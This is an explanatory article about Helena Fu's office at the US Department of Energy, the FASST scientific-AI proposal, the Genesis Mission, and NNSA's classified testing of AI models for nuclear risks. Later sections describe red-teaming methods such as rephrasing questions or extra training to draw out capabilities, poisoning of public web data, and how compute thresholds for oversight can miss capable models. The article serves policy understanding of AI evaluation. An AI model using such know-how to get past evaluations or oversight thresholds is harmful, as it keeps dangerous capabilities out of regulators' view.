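# Helena Fu on frontier AI for science at the US Department of Energy

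## Helena Fu, her office and the Department of Energy's part in AI policy

Helena Fu became the first director of the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies (CET) at the US Department of Energy (DOE) in December 2023. She also served as the department's Chief AI Officer. In testimony and interviews over the next year, she argued that DOE should build its own AI systems for science, test commercial models for weapons-related risks, protect the research in its laboratories and help supply the electricity that AI needs. She led the department's work on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST), a 2024 proposal to build those AI systems for science.

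Her office existed because of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI of 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That November, DOE renamed her office and gave the lead on AI to a new office.

### Why an energy department works on AI

DOE dates from 1977, but its oldest parts go back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. After the war the work passed to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which did both open and secret research. In *Testimony of Helena Fu*, Fu (2023) used this history to support DOE's claim to a role in AI. She told the House of Representatives that the commission had to keep the country ahead in nuclear science and train people who understood the technology well enough to control its risks. She presented AI as the next challenge of that kind, but said the department was "not starting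 from zero" this time.

The double role still shapes the department. Its 17 national laboratories, which include Oak Ridge, Argonne, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, do most of its research and together employ more than 70,000 people. According to the Department of Energy's *Organization Overviews* (2024), a briefing book for the incoming administration, 13 of the 17 answered to an under secretary for science and innovation. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, works to prevent their spread and provides reactors for the navy. NNSA spent $24.1 billion in fiscal 2024, compared with $14.0 billion for the offices under the science under secretary.

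DOE owns so many fast computers partly because of its weapons work. NNSA has to vouch for its warheads without exploding any, so its laboratories rely on simulation and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Civilian laboratories run similar machines for physics, chemistry and climate research. When Fu testified in 2023, DOE operated four of the ten fastest publicly benchmarked supercomputers in the world. The fastest, Frontier at Oak Ridge, was the country's first exascale machine, able to do at least 10^18 arithmetic operations a second. By September 2025 DOE had the top three, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025).

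The department also has data from its 34 national user facilities, where outside scientists can book time on large instruments. Fu called the department the country's largest producer of scientific data. Much of that data was not "AI-ready", meaning organised, documented and, where needed, labelled. Raw instrument output is of limited use for AI without this preparation.

All this makes a strong case for DOE as a user and builder of scientific AI. The case for giving it a say about commercial AI is less obvious, and rests on its secret knowledge of bomb design. The systems that worried Congress in 2023 were foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Private companies made the most capable ones, known as frontier models, and Fu granted that industry had played an "outsized role". But testing whether a chatbot gives away part of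 a bomb design requires people who know what a bomb design looks like, and those people work for NNSA and its laboratories. Such testing is usually called red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system produce harmful or faulty results.

### From city planning to technology policy

According to her official biography, the Department of Energy's *Helena Fu*, Fu has a bachelor's degree in urban studies and planning from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a master's in environmental and natural resource policy from Harvard. She worked for the consultancy ICF International and then for the engineering firm AECOM. According to an earlier version of the biography, she directed AECOM's China Sustainability Center and built up a new business there, planning cities and developments across Asia.

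From 2012 to 2018 she worked at the US embassy in Beijing, first as a deputy and later as energy attaché and head of DOE's China office. Her team covered energy, science and technology, and nuclear security. By 2019 she was a senior adviser in Washington, developing policy on international cooperation for DOE's Office of Science, according to a government fellowship profile, *Helena Fu*. At the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy she led the work on research security, which aims to protect federally funded research from foreign exploitation. That work produced a presidential memorandum, NSPM-33. She also served on the National Security Council as director for technology and national security, handling technology cooperation with allies. Her last post before CET was senior adviser to DOE's under secretary for science and innovation, MeriTalk reported.

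Fu came to AI through China and research security, without a background in laboratories or software. In a January 2024 interview for The Hill's *Managing emerging technology at the Energy Department*, she said that she did "not profess to be an expert in these things" and that her expertise was "systems thinking", by which she meant fitting the parts of the department together. That is a reasonable qualification for a coordinator, but because she didn't claim technical expertise, her technical claims are best read as the department's position, based on what laboratory staff had told her. She did have first-hand experience of China, having spent six years in Beijing on DOE business before she told the House that China was copying the model of DOE's national laboratories.

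### A small office with a wide remit

DOE opened CET on 12 December 2023, the day before Fu's first appearance in Congress. *DOE Launches Critical and Emerging Technology Office* (Taylor, 2023) noted that Executive Order 14110 required the office. The order included this requirement among measures on climate resilience and clean energy. *The US has a new plan for wielding AI* (McDonnell, 2023) said the office would help to fight climate change, prevent pandemics and protect national security.

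CET covered AI, biotechnology, quantum science and microelectronics, and reported to the under secretary for science and innovation. It was meant to apply DOE's expertise to the four technologies, coordinate the work of the laboratories and programme offices so that policymakers got a single account of it, and find partners in industry and universities. The idea predated the Biden order, as the first Trump administration had set up an AI and Technology Office at DOE. Its first director, Cheryl Ingstad, took her oath in 2020 (ExecutiveGov, *Cheryl Ingstad Takes Oath to Lead DOE AI Office*). Fu later described CET as that office's successor with more technologies added.

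CET was tiny despite that breadth. In August 2024 it had five federal employees, one more than DOE's Arctic Energy Office. It did not have its own budget line in fiscal 2024, and the department requested $5 million for 2025. The Secretary of Energy had created the office in response to the executive order, without a statute. A Senate bill, the Department of Energy AI Act, would have given it a basis in law.

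Fu told The Hill that the office would do no research itself and would concentrate on "setting a vision and coordinating across the department". The laboratories already did the research, but she thought DOE lacked a coherent picture of it. In the interview, she herself could put DOE's spending on AI-enabling technology at a billion dollars a year, but found it hard to say how many AI research projects the department had. She also thought too little of the work got noticed because of the word "energy" in the agency's name.

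She also did not expect the office to regulate. DOE would do scientific work that other agencies could base their rules on, and it was already working with the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on "model guardrails" that might feed into later regulation. Commerce set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST to test advanced models, so Commerce rather than DOE led on commercial AI from the start.

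Her second post, Chief AI Officer, covered DOE's own use of AI, and she held it at times in an acting capacity. The order made each agency's officer responsible for coordinating its use of AI, and for both promoting innovation and managing the risks. Fu shared the work with Bridget Carper, a deputy chief information officer who, FedScoop reported, became DOE's responsible AI official that same month.

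The White House budget office wrote the detailed rules. Its draft guidance told agencies to name a Chief AI Officer, convene an AI governance board, write a strategy and publish an inventory of the AI they used, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's staff memo, *Energy and Commerce Full Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The final version, memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024, gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to put minimum safeguards, such as testing before use, around any AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to stop using any such AI that lacked the safeguards by then, unless they had an extension or a waiver. Fu co-wrote DOE's September 2024 plan for complying with the memorandum. The rules did not cover AI that companies sold to the public. They also exempted national security systems, which is a large exemption for DOE because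 it maintains nuclear weapons.

Much of the scheme remained in place after the administration that wrote it left office. In October 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) announced a new plan under a replacement memorandum, M-25-21. Its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) still has sections on deciding which uses of AI count as "high-impact" and on terminating those that do not comply.

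### What Executive Order 14110 asked of DOE

The order directed more than 50 federal bodies to take more than 100 actions. DOE's share was large, and Fu described it at the end of her House testimony. Nine months later she gave a progress report to the department's Basic Energy Sciences Advisory Committee, in slides titled *DOE’s Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024). The table compares the testimony with the progress report.

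| Task, as Fu listed it in December 2023 | Entry in her slides of September 2024 |
|---|---|
| Expand partnerships to build foundation models for science, energy and national security | Tools, models and partnerships, with no model named |
| Train 500 new scientists in a pilot programme | Pilot programme to train AI researchers |
| Help set up a research network on privacy-enhancing technologies | Network launched with the National Science Foundation |
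| Contribute to a global AI research agenda | In development |
| Examine AI for grid planning, permitting, investment and operations | Identifying energy applications of AI |
| Develop testbeds for safe and trustworthy AI | Testbeds available |
| Assess AI risks to critical infrastructure | Initial risk assessment for energy infrastructure delivered |
| Help with red-teaming; evaluate misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Testing and model evaluation for those threats and for cyber threats |
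| Reduce risks where AI meets biology | No separate entry |
| Help define which models and computing clusters companies must report | Understanding model thresholds and performance |

The reporting task depended on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The order provisionally set the threshold for most models at 10^26 operations. A machine running at 10^18 operations a second would take 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to perform that many.

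By September 2024, DOE had made fairly concrete progress on four of the entries: the testbeds, the workforce training, the privacy network and the risk assessment. A testbed is a controlled setting where researchers can try out AI hardware or software before anyone depends on it. DOE kept investing in testbeds after the order was revoked, and in October 2025 it counted dedicated AI testbeds at seven facilities.

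Privacy-enhancing technologies let people learn from data without exposing it. Fu had given the House an example from DOE's research, a project called PALISADE-X. Several health organisations each hold patient records that they cannot share, so the researchers send the model to each organisation. It is trained at the sites in turn or in parallel, using all the records without moving them.

The slides are a self-report with little detail. They include no count of people trained and no results from the weapons-related tests. DOE had clearly met many of its deadlines, which ran from 30 to 365 days, but meeting them does not show whether the products were good.

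Fu spoke for the department at two hearings. On 13 December 2023 she appeared before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce with Saif Khan of the Commerce Department and Micky Tripathi of the Department of Health and Human Services. On 12 September 2024 she addressed the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources (Fu, 2024, *Testimony of Helena Fu*). The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-404* lists the other witnesses as Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures.

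The order had opponents from the beginning. At the House hearing, the Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, said that parts of it "started down the path of the European Union", whose rules she blamed for driving out innovation, the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy* reported that day. The complaint fit DOE's tasks poorly, since most involved research, training and testing. But the office depended on the same order as the parts that Republicans disliked.

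### What became of the office and of Fu

Trump had promised to revoke the order, and after he won the November 2024 election the office's future was in doubt. In an interview for Latitude Media's *Urgency and purpose*, Fu responded by pointing out that Trump's first administration had created DOE's earlier AI office.

CET outlasted the order by about ten months. The department's organisation chart of January 2025 included it, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), and so did DOE's AI strategy of October 2025. On 20 November 2025, DOE announced a reorganisation. McKenzie (2025) wrote in *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization* that CET "is now the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps". A separate new office, the Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, leads and coordinates DOE's work on supercomputers and AI, according to McDonald, Hantson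 and colleagues (2025) in *DOE Releases Updated Agency Structure and Organization Chart*. Both offices report to the under secretary for science, Darío Gil. He also heads the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme to speed up science with AI, and was still running it a year later, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

The renamed office kept at least one of CET's duties. Under a later Department of Energy policy on generative AI, it and the office of the chief information officer support the Chief AI Officer.

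Public documents do not establish when Fu left the job or what she has done since. The last dated document that shows her in it is a law firm's chart of 30 May 2025, Mintz's *DOE Organization Update* (2025), which lists "Helen Fu" as head of CET. The compliance plan of September 2025 gives the Chief AI Officer's title but no name. The Department of Energy's *Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* page still listed her as director in April 2026, but the office had lost that name five months earlier, so the page is not reliable evidence that she was still there.

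## The FASST proposal: data, computers and scientific AI models

DOE announced FASST in May 2024 at a technology expo in Washington. Deputy secretary David Turk asked the audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. In a roadmap that July, DOE promised "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems", according to its *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). DOE already had much of the hardware and data for this, but it needed money from Congress for the large new programme.

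### The four parts

The plan covered AI-ready data, frontier-scale computers, trustworthy models and applications, and each part was meant to supply the next. Fu repeatedly used the power grid as an example. The details of the grid model below are illustrative.

Sensors on the grid record voltages and power flows, utilities log faults and repairs, and weather services record temperature and wind. Before a model can learn from these records, someone has to align the timestamps, convert the units, flag the gaps and mark which readings came just before a fault. Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge told senators that many people underestimate this work, and that it was the most important part of FASST, though not the most exciting (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research*, 2025). The result should be a collection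 that many teams can use. Fu told Senator Lisa Murkowski that she wanted to "knit together" climate, energy and grid data, including public data that DOE had not collected itself.

The computers are used to train a model on that collection. DOE's supercomputers combine ordinary processors, which are good at simulation, with graphics processors, which are good at AI training. A grid project could use the ordinary processors to simulate failures that rarely happen on the real grid, then use the graphics processors to train a model on the real and simulated records together. FASST also called for a new generation of machines that would use less energy.

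Training produces a foundation model that has learned how a change in one place affects power flows elsewhere. Engineers could adapt it to one region or one task. To call it trustworthy, they would have to test it on events that were not in its training data and check that its answers obey physics, for instance that the power entering a junction equals the power leaving it. This part of FASST also covered testing other developers' models for dangerous abilities.

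The application is the tool an operator uses. It might forecast that a line will overload on a hot afternoon and suggest which power stations should change their output beforehand. DOE had published two reports on AI and energy that April. According to Utility Dive, they found that AI could help manage the grid and lower its costs, but that "naïvely" deployed AI could expose it to cyber or physical attack. Fu's other proposed applications included finding critical minerals underground and modernising nuclear weapons.

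### Why the government should build it

Fu told Axios that FASST would take on problems that the private sector "won't be investing in or can't invest in". A company can't, for example, train a model on classified weapons data unless the government lets it. It could build a model of thawing permafrost, but it probably won't if few customers would pay for one. Divyansh Kaushik, the policy analyst who testified alongside Fu, made a similar point about incentives and data. But in the same answer he mentioned that Nvidia had built a simulated copy of the Earth to predict extreme weather, so companies do sometimes take on problems of this kind.

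Her case is strongest for weapons work, where DOE is the only customer and holds the data. It is weaker for the grid, because utilities already have good reason to pay for software that prevents blackouts. Fu noted in her written testimony that private owners hold much of the country's energy infrastructure. DOE would have needed their data as well as its own.

Fu also argued in her testimony that the government needs its own technical capabilities to understand and govern AI, because "we cannot rely on external actors" for energy resilience, scientific leadership and nuclear deterrence. She still called for partnerships with industry, and one of DOE's showcase results, a battery material that uses 70% less lithium, came from work with Microsoft. Kaushik supported FASST but saw a danger in housing all the classified models at DOE. An adversary who got into such a model could extract its secrets,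 which would make it "a single point of attack".

Fu made the case for FASST's models in reply to Senator Angus King, who had read out a poem about the committee that he had asked ChatGPT to write in the style of Robert W. Service. The poem was fluent but wrongly included a senator from Texas. Fu said that commercial language models learn from what people have written on the internet, while FASST's models would learn from scientific data that follows the laws of mathematics, biology or physics and "where we can trust the provenance". She said this mattered for the grid because the stakes were "lights on or lights off".

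Knowing where data comes from does protect against one danger. Gleason had told the same hearing that adversaries can fill public websites with disinformation, which then biases any model whose developers collect it. A grid model trained only on verified sensor records would avoid that, but it could still be wrong. Blackouts are rare, so even a perfect record contains few of them, and a model may do badly when operators need it most. The grid also changes as new data centres and solar farms connect to it, so even authentic records become outdated. A model trained on accurate measurements can also give physically impossible answers, because it learns patterns that fit the examples. Its developers have to build in the physical limits or check each answer against them. King seems to have noticed that Fu was answering a different question. He said that he was "assuming it's trustworthy data"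 and asked again whether AI could help to run the grid more efficiently, and Fu said yes.

### How much computing 10^26 operations is

Frontier, the Oak Ridge supercomputer, gives a sense of what "frontier-scale" meant. On the standard benchmark for supercomputers, it ran at about 1.2 × 10^18 operations a second. To reach the executive order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, it would need

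10^26 ÷ (1.2 × 10^18) ≈ 8.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 2.6 years.

That overstates the time, because the benchmark uses 64-bit numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits. AI training can use less precise numbers, mostly of 16 bits or fewer, and chips built for these smaller numbers can do many more operations a second. If Frontier ran ten times as fast this way, the same job would take about 96 days.

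No training run reaches a machine's top speed, though, because processors wait for data from memory and from each other, and with tens of thousands of them, some fail during the run. At a third of the faster rate, the run would take about nine and a half months. During that time it would occupy an entire machine that scientists in many fields share.

Gleason told senators that Oak Ridge had worked with the chipmaker AMD and Microsoft on software that can use Frontier to train a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This does not mean that such a model has been fully trained. A common rule of thumb is that the number of operations needed for training is six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the small units into which developers divide their data. By that rule, a trillion-parameter model would reach 10^26 operations after training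 on about 17 trillion tokens.

A model of the grid can be much smaller than that. DOE could train many specialised scientific models on its Frontier supercomputer without FASST. It would need new machines and far more money to train models on the scale of the leading companies' systems, which is what the word "frontier" implied.

### The money, the bill and the request for information

The Biden administration asked Congress for $455 million for FASST. Kaushik, who called FASST arguably the administration's most important AI initiative, told Axios that the request was "a starting point" and that DOE would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years. A former congressional staffer said the laboratories had discussed similar sums in briefings the year before.

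Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski proposed a sum between the two. Their Department of Energy AI Act would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to provide the money each year. Manchin told his committee that the bill would set up AI research hubs at the laboratories, develop foundation models for energy and national security, check the safety of new language models and create a programme for evaluating risks. He listed Hewlett Packard Enterprise, AMD, Intel, Arm, Micron and the Energy Sciences Coalition as supporters. Most of them had a commercial interest, since DOE buys supercomputers and these companies make the machines or parts for them. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025, which was also when Manchin left the Senate.

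In September 2024, DOE also asked the public how it should design FASST. Its request for information covered the four parts, the workforce and how to run the initiative. DOE asked which kinds of scientific and energy data it should turn into tokens first, which other organisations held useful data, and what risks it should consider before releasing scientific collections to everyone. These questions show that planning was still at an early stage four months after the launch.

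The trade association SIIA (2024) supported FASST, calling it one of the government's most significant efforts to realise the potential of AI, and praised DOE for consulting the public. SIIA's nearly 400 members include academic publishers and data analytics companies. These companies had a direct stake in the outcome of the consultation, because the government could buy their products for a collection of scientific text and data, or offer a free collection that competed with them.

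### Overlap with the National Science Foundation, and the shortage of staff

At the September hearing, Manchin supported FASST but worried that the government was paying for the same thing twice. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, was piloting a national AI research resource to give academics access to computing, but DOE already had the computers. Manchin asked Fu whether Congress had directed money to NSF to "recreate what you are already doing".

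Fu declined to criticise NSF. She said that NSF trains people and gives grants to institutions across the country, while DOE builds large facilities and brings big teams together to solve particular problems. She called the roles "very, very complementary". As evidence, she said that DOE had kept an older Oak Ridge supercomputer, Summit, running longer so that researchers in NSF's pilot could use it. Gleason added that many had signed up and that laboratory scientists helped them use it.

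The pilot's use of Summit is good evidence that the agencies cooperated. It also partly supports Manchin's position, since the pilot depended on a DOE machine. Fu's distinction is more convincing for projects such as a grid model, which need engineers, classified threat information and a supercomputer in one place, a combination that university grants rarely provide.

Staffing was the harder problem. Fu told Senator John Hoeven that companies were paying "quite a lot more" than the laboratories, and that people came to DOE for the mission and for machines they could not use elsewhere. Gleason said that he lost many staff to American industry, though he could not think of anyone who had left for another country. Kaushik compared the laboratories to a restaurant with fancy knives and no Michelin-star chefs. None of them offered a way to close the pay gap. The mission did help Fu recruit Charles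 McMillan, a former director of Los Alamos, who came out of retirement to work with her on the AI initiative. He died in a car accident the week before the hearing.

Fu's House testimony put the laboratories' workforce at more than 70,000 in 2023. Her Senate testimony nine months later put it at over 40,000, including support staff, although DOE's July roadmap described the 40,000 as "scientists". The two figures probably count different groups, since a loss of 30,000 people in nine months would have been noticed. Neither figure shows how many employees could train a large model, which is the number that mattered for FASST.

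### From FASST to the Genesis Mission

In November 2025 the Trump administration, which had not taken up FASST under that name, launched the Genesis Mission. DOE also leads this programme, which aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as "building the world's most powerful scientific platform", which is close to the language of the 2024 roadmap. The two programmes are also similar in substance, but both start from the same laboratories, machines and data, so the similarity is not evidence that Fu shaped Genesis.

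Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, said a year after its launch that "a huge amount of effort" was still needed to make existing datasets AI-ready (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Gleason had said much the same in 2024.

New computers remain central. DOE plans three AI supercomputers, Lux, Equinox and Solstice, at Oak Ridge and Argonne. It is also building the American Science Cloud to connect models, curated data and computing across the laboratories. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that DOE had announced $40 million for the cloud by April 2026.

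The biggest change is in the models. Fu had contrasted commercial chatbots with the scientific models that DOE would build, but Genesis gives its research teams commercial models, along with software for running AI agents. Companies have pledged $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support. Some teams still develop specialised tools. One, led by the University of California San Diego, plans to enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold so that models can train on it. But Fu's answer to King implied that researchers would choose between a general model and a scientific one, and in 2026 they are not expected to. Trustworthiness, one of FASST's four parts, also receives less emphasis. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) promotes speed and productivity and does not mention the safety of the models.

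Genesis has gone much further than FASST did with applications. DOE started with 26 challenges, including delivering fusion energy faster, better predicting water supplies for energy and safeguarding nuclear materials, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* by the think tank IFP. IFP thought the programme's concrete goals were still too unclear and urged Congress to demand better ones. More than 15 agencies have since contributed to a wider list that also covers health and infrastructure.

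DOE received over 5,000 applications for its first round and chose 278 in July 2026. According to DOE, universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four, although E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* described the funding as a shift away from universities and towards individual researchers. The largest project will spend $60 million over three years on using AI to build and run nuclear facilities more quickly, safely and cheaply.

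In October DOE added 12 larger awards worth $159 million and six smaller ones, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). It put the first-year total at 297, though the three award counts add up to 296. The larger projects include a simulated copy of an experimental fusion machine and a shared system for running particle accelerators. Most of the teams have had only a few months to work, so the number of projects measures activity and is little evidence of whether Genesis is speeding up science.

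### Who pays for Genesis

DOE announced $320 million for the first Genesis investments in December 2025, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). It offered another $293 million for research projects the following March. In July 2026, the White House announced more than $5 billion, a total that combines commitments from about 15 agencies (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). But on the day the projects were announced, the White House's senior science adviser said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026).

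For 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for the Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which oversees Genesis, and proposed a 13% cut to DOE's Office of Science, the main federal funder of the physical sciences. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) treats the $1.2 billion as money moved from the Office of Science. Zhang reported instead that it would come from funds Congress had given to hydrogen projects under Biden, and would pay for the three supercomputers and some quantum computing. The administration requested $3 million for Fu's former office.

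Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion. The House bill gave the AI office nothing and raised the Office of Science's budget. Wilkinson reported that the Senate's draft allowed up to $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. In late November 2026, Congress had not passed a final budget, and Gil said the programme was "limited by funding".

Scientists had feared from the start that Genesis would grow at their expense. When DOE created the AI office in November 2025, the journalist Adrian Cho reported that they worried it would be carved out of the Office of Science. At a later House hearing, Representative Deborah Ross welcomed Genesis but warned that cuts elsewhere in DOE would harm it, AIP reported. The dispute intensified in 2026 over money that Congress had already provided. Granted AI's *DOE’s AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants* put Genesis's share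 of the Office of Science's budget at nearly 10%. In another Granted AI article, Almeida (2026) wrote that nuclear physicists at the laboratories had learned in March that their programme budgets would shrink by about a third.

Granted AI is a grant-advice company, so its figures need better support than it gives them. Nearly 10% of the budget would be roughly $800 million, more than the $320 million and $293 million combined. Congress raised the nuclear physics budget from $826 million to $866 million for 2026, according to the House Science Committee, so if the physicists' grants did shrink, that was DOE's choice. Gil disputed the reports of diverted funds in an interview with Zhang in November. A breakdown of what each programme spent on ordinary grants in 2025 and 2026 would settle the dispute.

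## Testing AI models for weapons risks and protecting laboratory research

Fu wanted DOE to test other developers' models as well as build its own. In her House testimony, she gave three reasons why companies could not handle AI's risks alone. Much of the information about threats is secret and stays within the intelligence agencies and the national security establishment. Companies invest in what their customers want, so they may neglect harms that fall on everyone else. American companies also now face well-resourced rival states that want to overtake the United States.

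The secrecy argument is the strongest, because a company can't show its own physicists classified weapon designs. The point about customers supports government oversight, though not necessarily by DOE. Rivalry with other states is a reason to spend more on AI, but it can conflict with testing, because a government that fears falling behind will be reluctant to hold a model back.

### How nuclear testing works

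Fu told senators in September 2024 that NNSA had been "focused on this issue" before Executive Order 14110. She said it had been evaluating both proprietary models and open ones, which anyone can download, "for some time now". Her House testimony six weeks after the order supports the claim about timing, because she said then that NNSA was already working with companies to analyse what their models produced.

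Testers can download an open model, but for a proprietary one they depend on the developer, who can provide either internet access or a copy. Test questions can themselves contain classified details, and a weapons expert who types one into a company's chatbot discloses it to the company. A full test therefore requires a copy of the model on a government computer approved for classified information. In a national security memorandum in October 2024, President Biden told DOE to develop the technical and legal means to move models onto such computers quickly.

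NNSA then pairs data scientists with nuclear and radiological experts. The data scientists know how to bring out a model's full capabilities, for instance by rephrasing a question or giving the model extra training. The weapons experts hold security clearances and can tell whether the model's answers are right.

Testers have to judge whether the model gives an attacker help that would be hard to find elsewhere. A correct answer alone is not alarming, since textbooks contain a lot of nuclear physics. Biden's memorandum called for testing models as their developers supplied them and, where appropriate, after modifications that might bring out more ability. It also called for automated tests, which staff can repeat on each new model, and for a way for human experts to question the models directly.

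The detailed results have to stay secret, because if NNSA published which answers were right, an attacker would know which ones to trust. So outsiders can't check whether the tests are any good. Even if the tests showed that a model knew a great deal about nuclear weapons, the model would remove only one of an attacker's obstacles, because a weapon also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply.

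### Who tests what

In 2024 the Departments of Energy and Commerce agreed in a *Memorandum of Understanding* on how to share the work. The table shows the main responsibilities of each.

| Work | DOE, including NNSA | Commerce, through NIST and the AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological tests | Leads, both classified and unclassified | Cleared staff can learn the classified results if they need to |
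| Chemical and biological tests | Carries out classified and unclassified tests | Leads unclassified tests |
| Tests for cyberattack, autonomy and loss of control | Offers computers and testbeds | Leads unclassified tests |
| Access to companies' models | Uses the access | Negotiates for both departments |

Companies benefit from having a single negotiator, but this means that Commerce, which has no weapons laboratories, negotiates whether NNSA gets a copy of a model or only a connection to it. The agreement creates no legal obligations, transfers no money, and gives neither department the power to make a company cooperate.

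The memorandum names Fu as DOE's coordinator, so it is puzzling that she told the Senate on 12 September 2024 that DOE was "working on an MOU with the AI Safety Institute". At least two of the three signatories had already signed it: DOE's under secretary for science on 22 July and NIST's director on 22 August. No date appears beside the name of the third, NNSA's administrator, Jill Hruby. Fu may have been waiting for Hruby's signature, or avoiding mentioning the signing before the departments announced it. They had intended to publicise the memorandum within 30 days of signing but waited until 30 October, when the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) described it as "signed earlier this year".

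Biden's national security memorandum gave NNSA a firmer mandate to lead the nuclear and radiological testing of frontier models for the whole government, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). DOE had 120 days to seek to build a system for rapid testing and 180 days to complete its first evaluations, each within 30 days of getting a model in a suitably secure form. Within 270 days, and every year after, it had to send the president its findings, any corrections it recommended and a judgement on whether its methods were good enough. The AI Safety Institute would be the main contact with a developer whose model proved dangerous.

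That annual judgement on methods was a useful check on tests that the public can't see. But the deadlines fell in February, April and July 2025, after the administration that set them had left office.

In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The institute chaired it, and DOE joined with ten of its laboratories, including all three weapons laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). The Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health also joined. The taskforce was meant to develop new tests and run joint red-teaming exercises. The agreement between DOE and Commerce could not do this for agencies outside those two departments.

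Fu thought the laboratories could contribute more than nuclear expertise. In her written Senate testimony, she said that FASST would give the AI Safety Institute computing resources and "an independent ability to detect inflection points in model capabilities". She meant that the government should be able to notice a sudden jump in models' abilities without relying on the companies to report it.

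### The 10^26 threshold

Testing a model closely requires experts, who are scarce, so officials need a quick way to decide which models to test. Executive Order 14110 relied on the amount of computation used in training. When Senator John Hoeven asked how to measure who was ahead in AI, Fu began with the order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

According to the hearing transcript, she called this the "amount of power" used to train a model, but she meant training compute. Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and a more efficient computer can perform the same 10^26 operations with less electricity.

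Hoeven objected that the figure was "just an input". Fu agreed that it was an "imperfect" measure of capability and said that DOE and other agencies were looking for alternatives, such as examining the data a model was trained on, because size was not the only thing that mattered. She also pointed to NNSA's red-teaming, which compares what models can do.

She was right about capability, but red-teaming can't replace a compute threshold. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and an official can use that estimate without knowing what the model can do. Red-teaming requires a model that already exists and that the government knows about. Officials can use a threshold to decide which developers to call, then use tests to find out whether there is anything to worry about.

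A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve, because developers can reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would then need

10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 operations in 2026.

It would be just as capable as before, but well below the threshold.

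Anthropic has since shown that this is a practical problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training, and thought it was bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters. A reply pointed out that Kaplan said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have used more. The old threshold may therefore still catch the largest models while missing others that are nearly as capable.

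Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, since it would probably bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation. Still, at the illustrative rate above, a tenfold cut would offset only a little over three years of progress. McCandlish also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

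Kaplan was responding to a different proposal. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss reflects ability more directly than compute does, because it measures a result of training. But it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. NNSA could not answer its question with either measure. Fu's point about data matters because a mediocre general model could still reveal too much about weapons if it had been trained on the wrong data.

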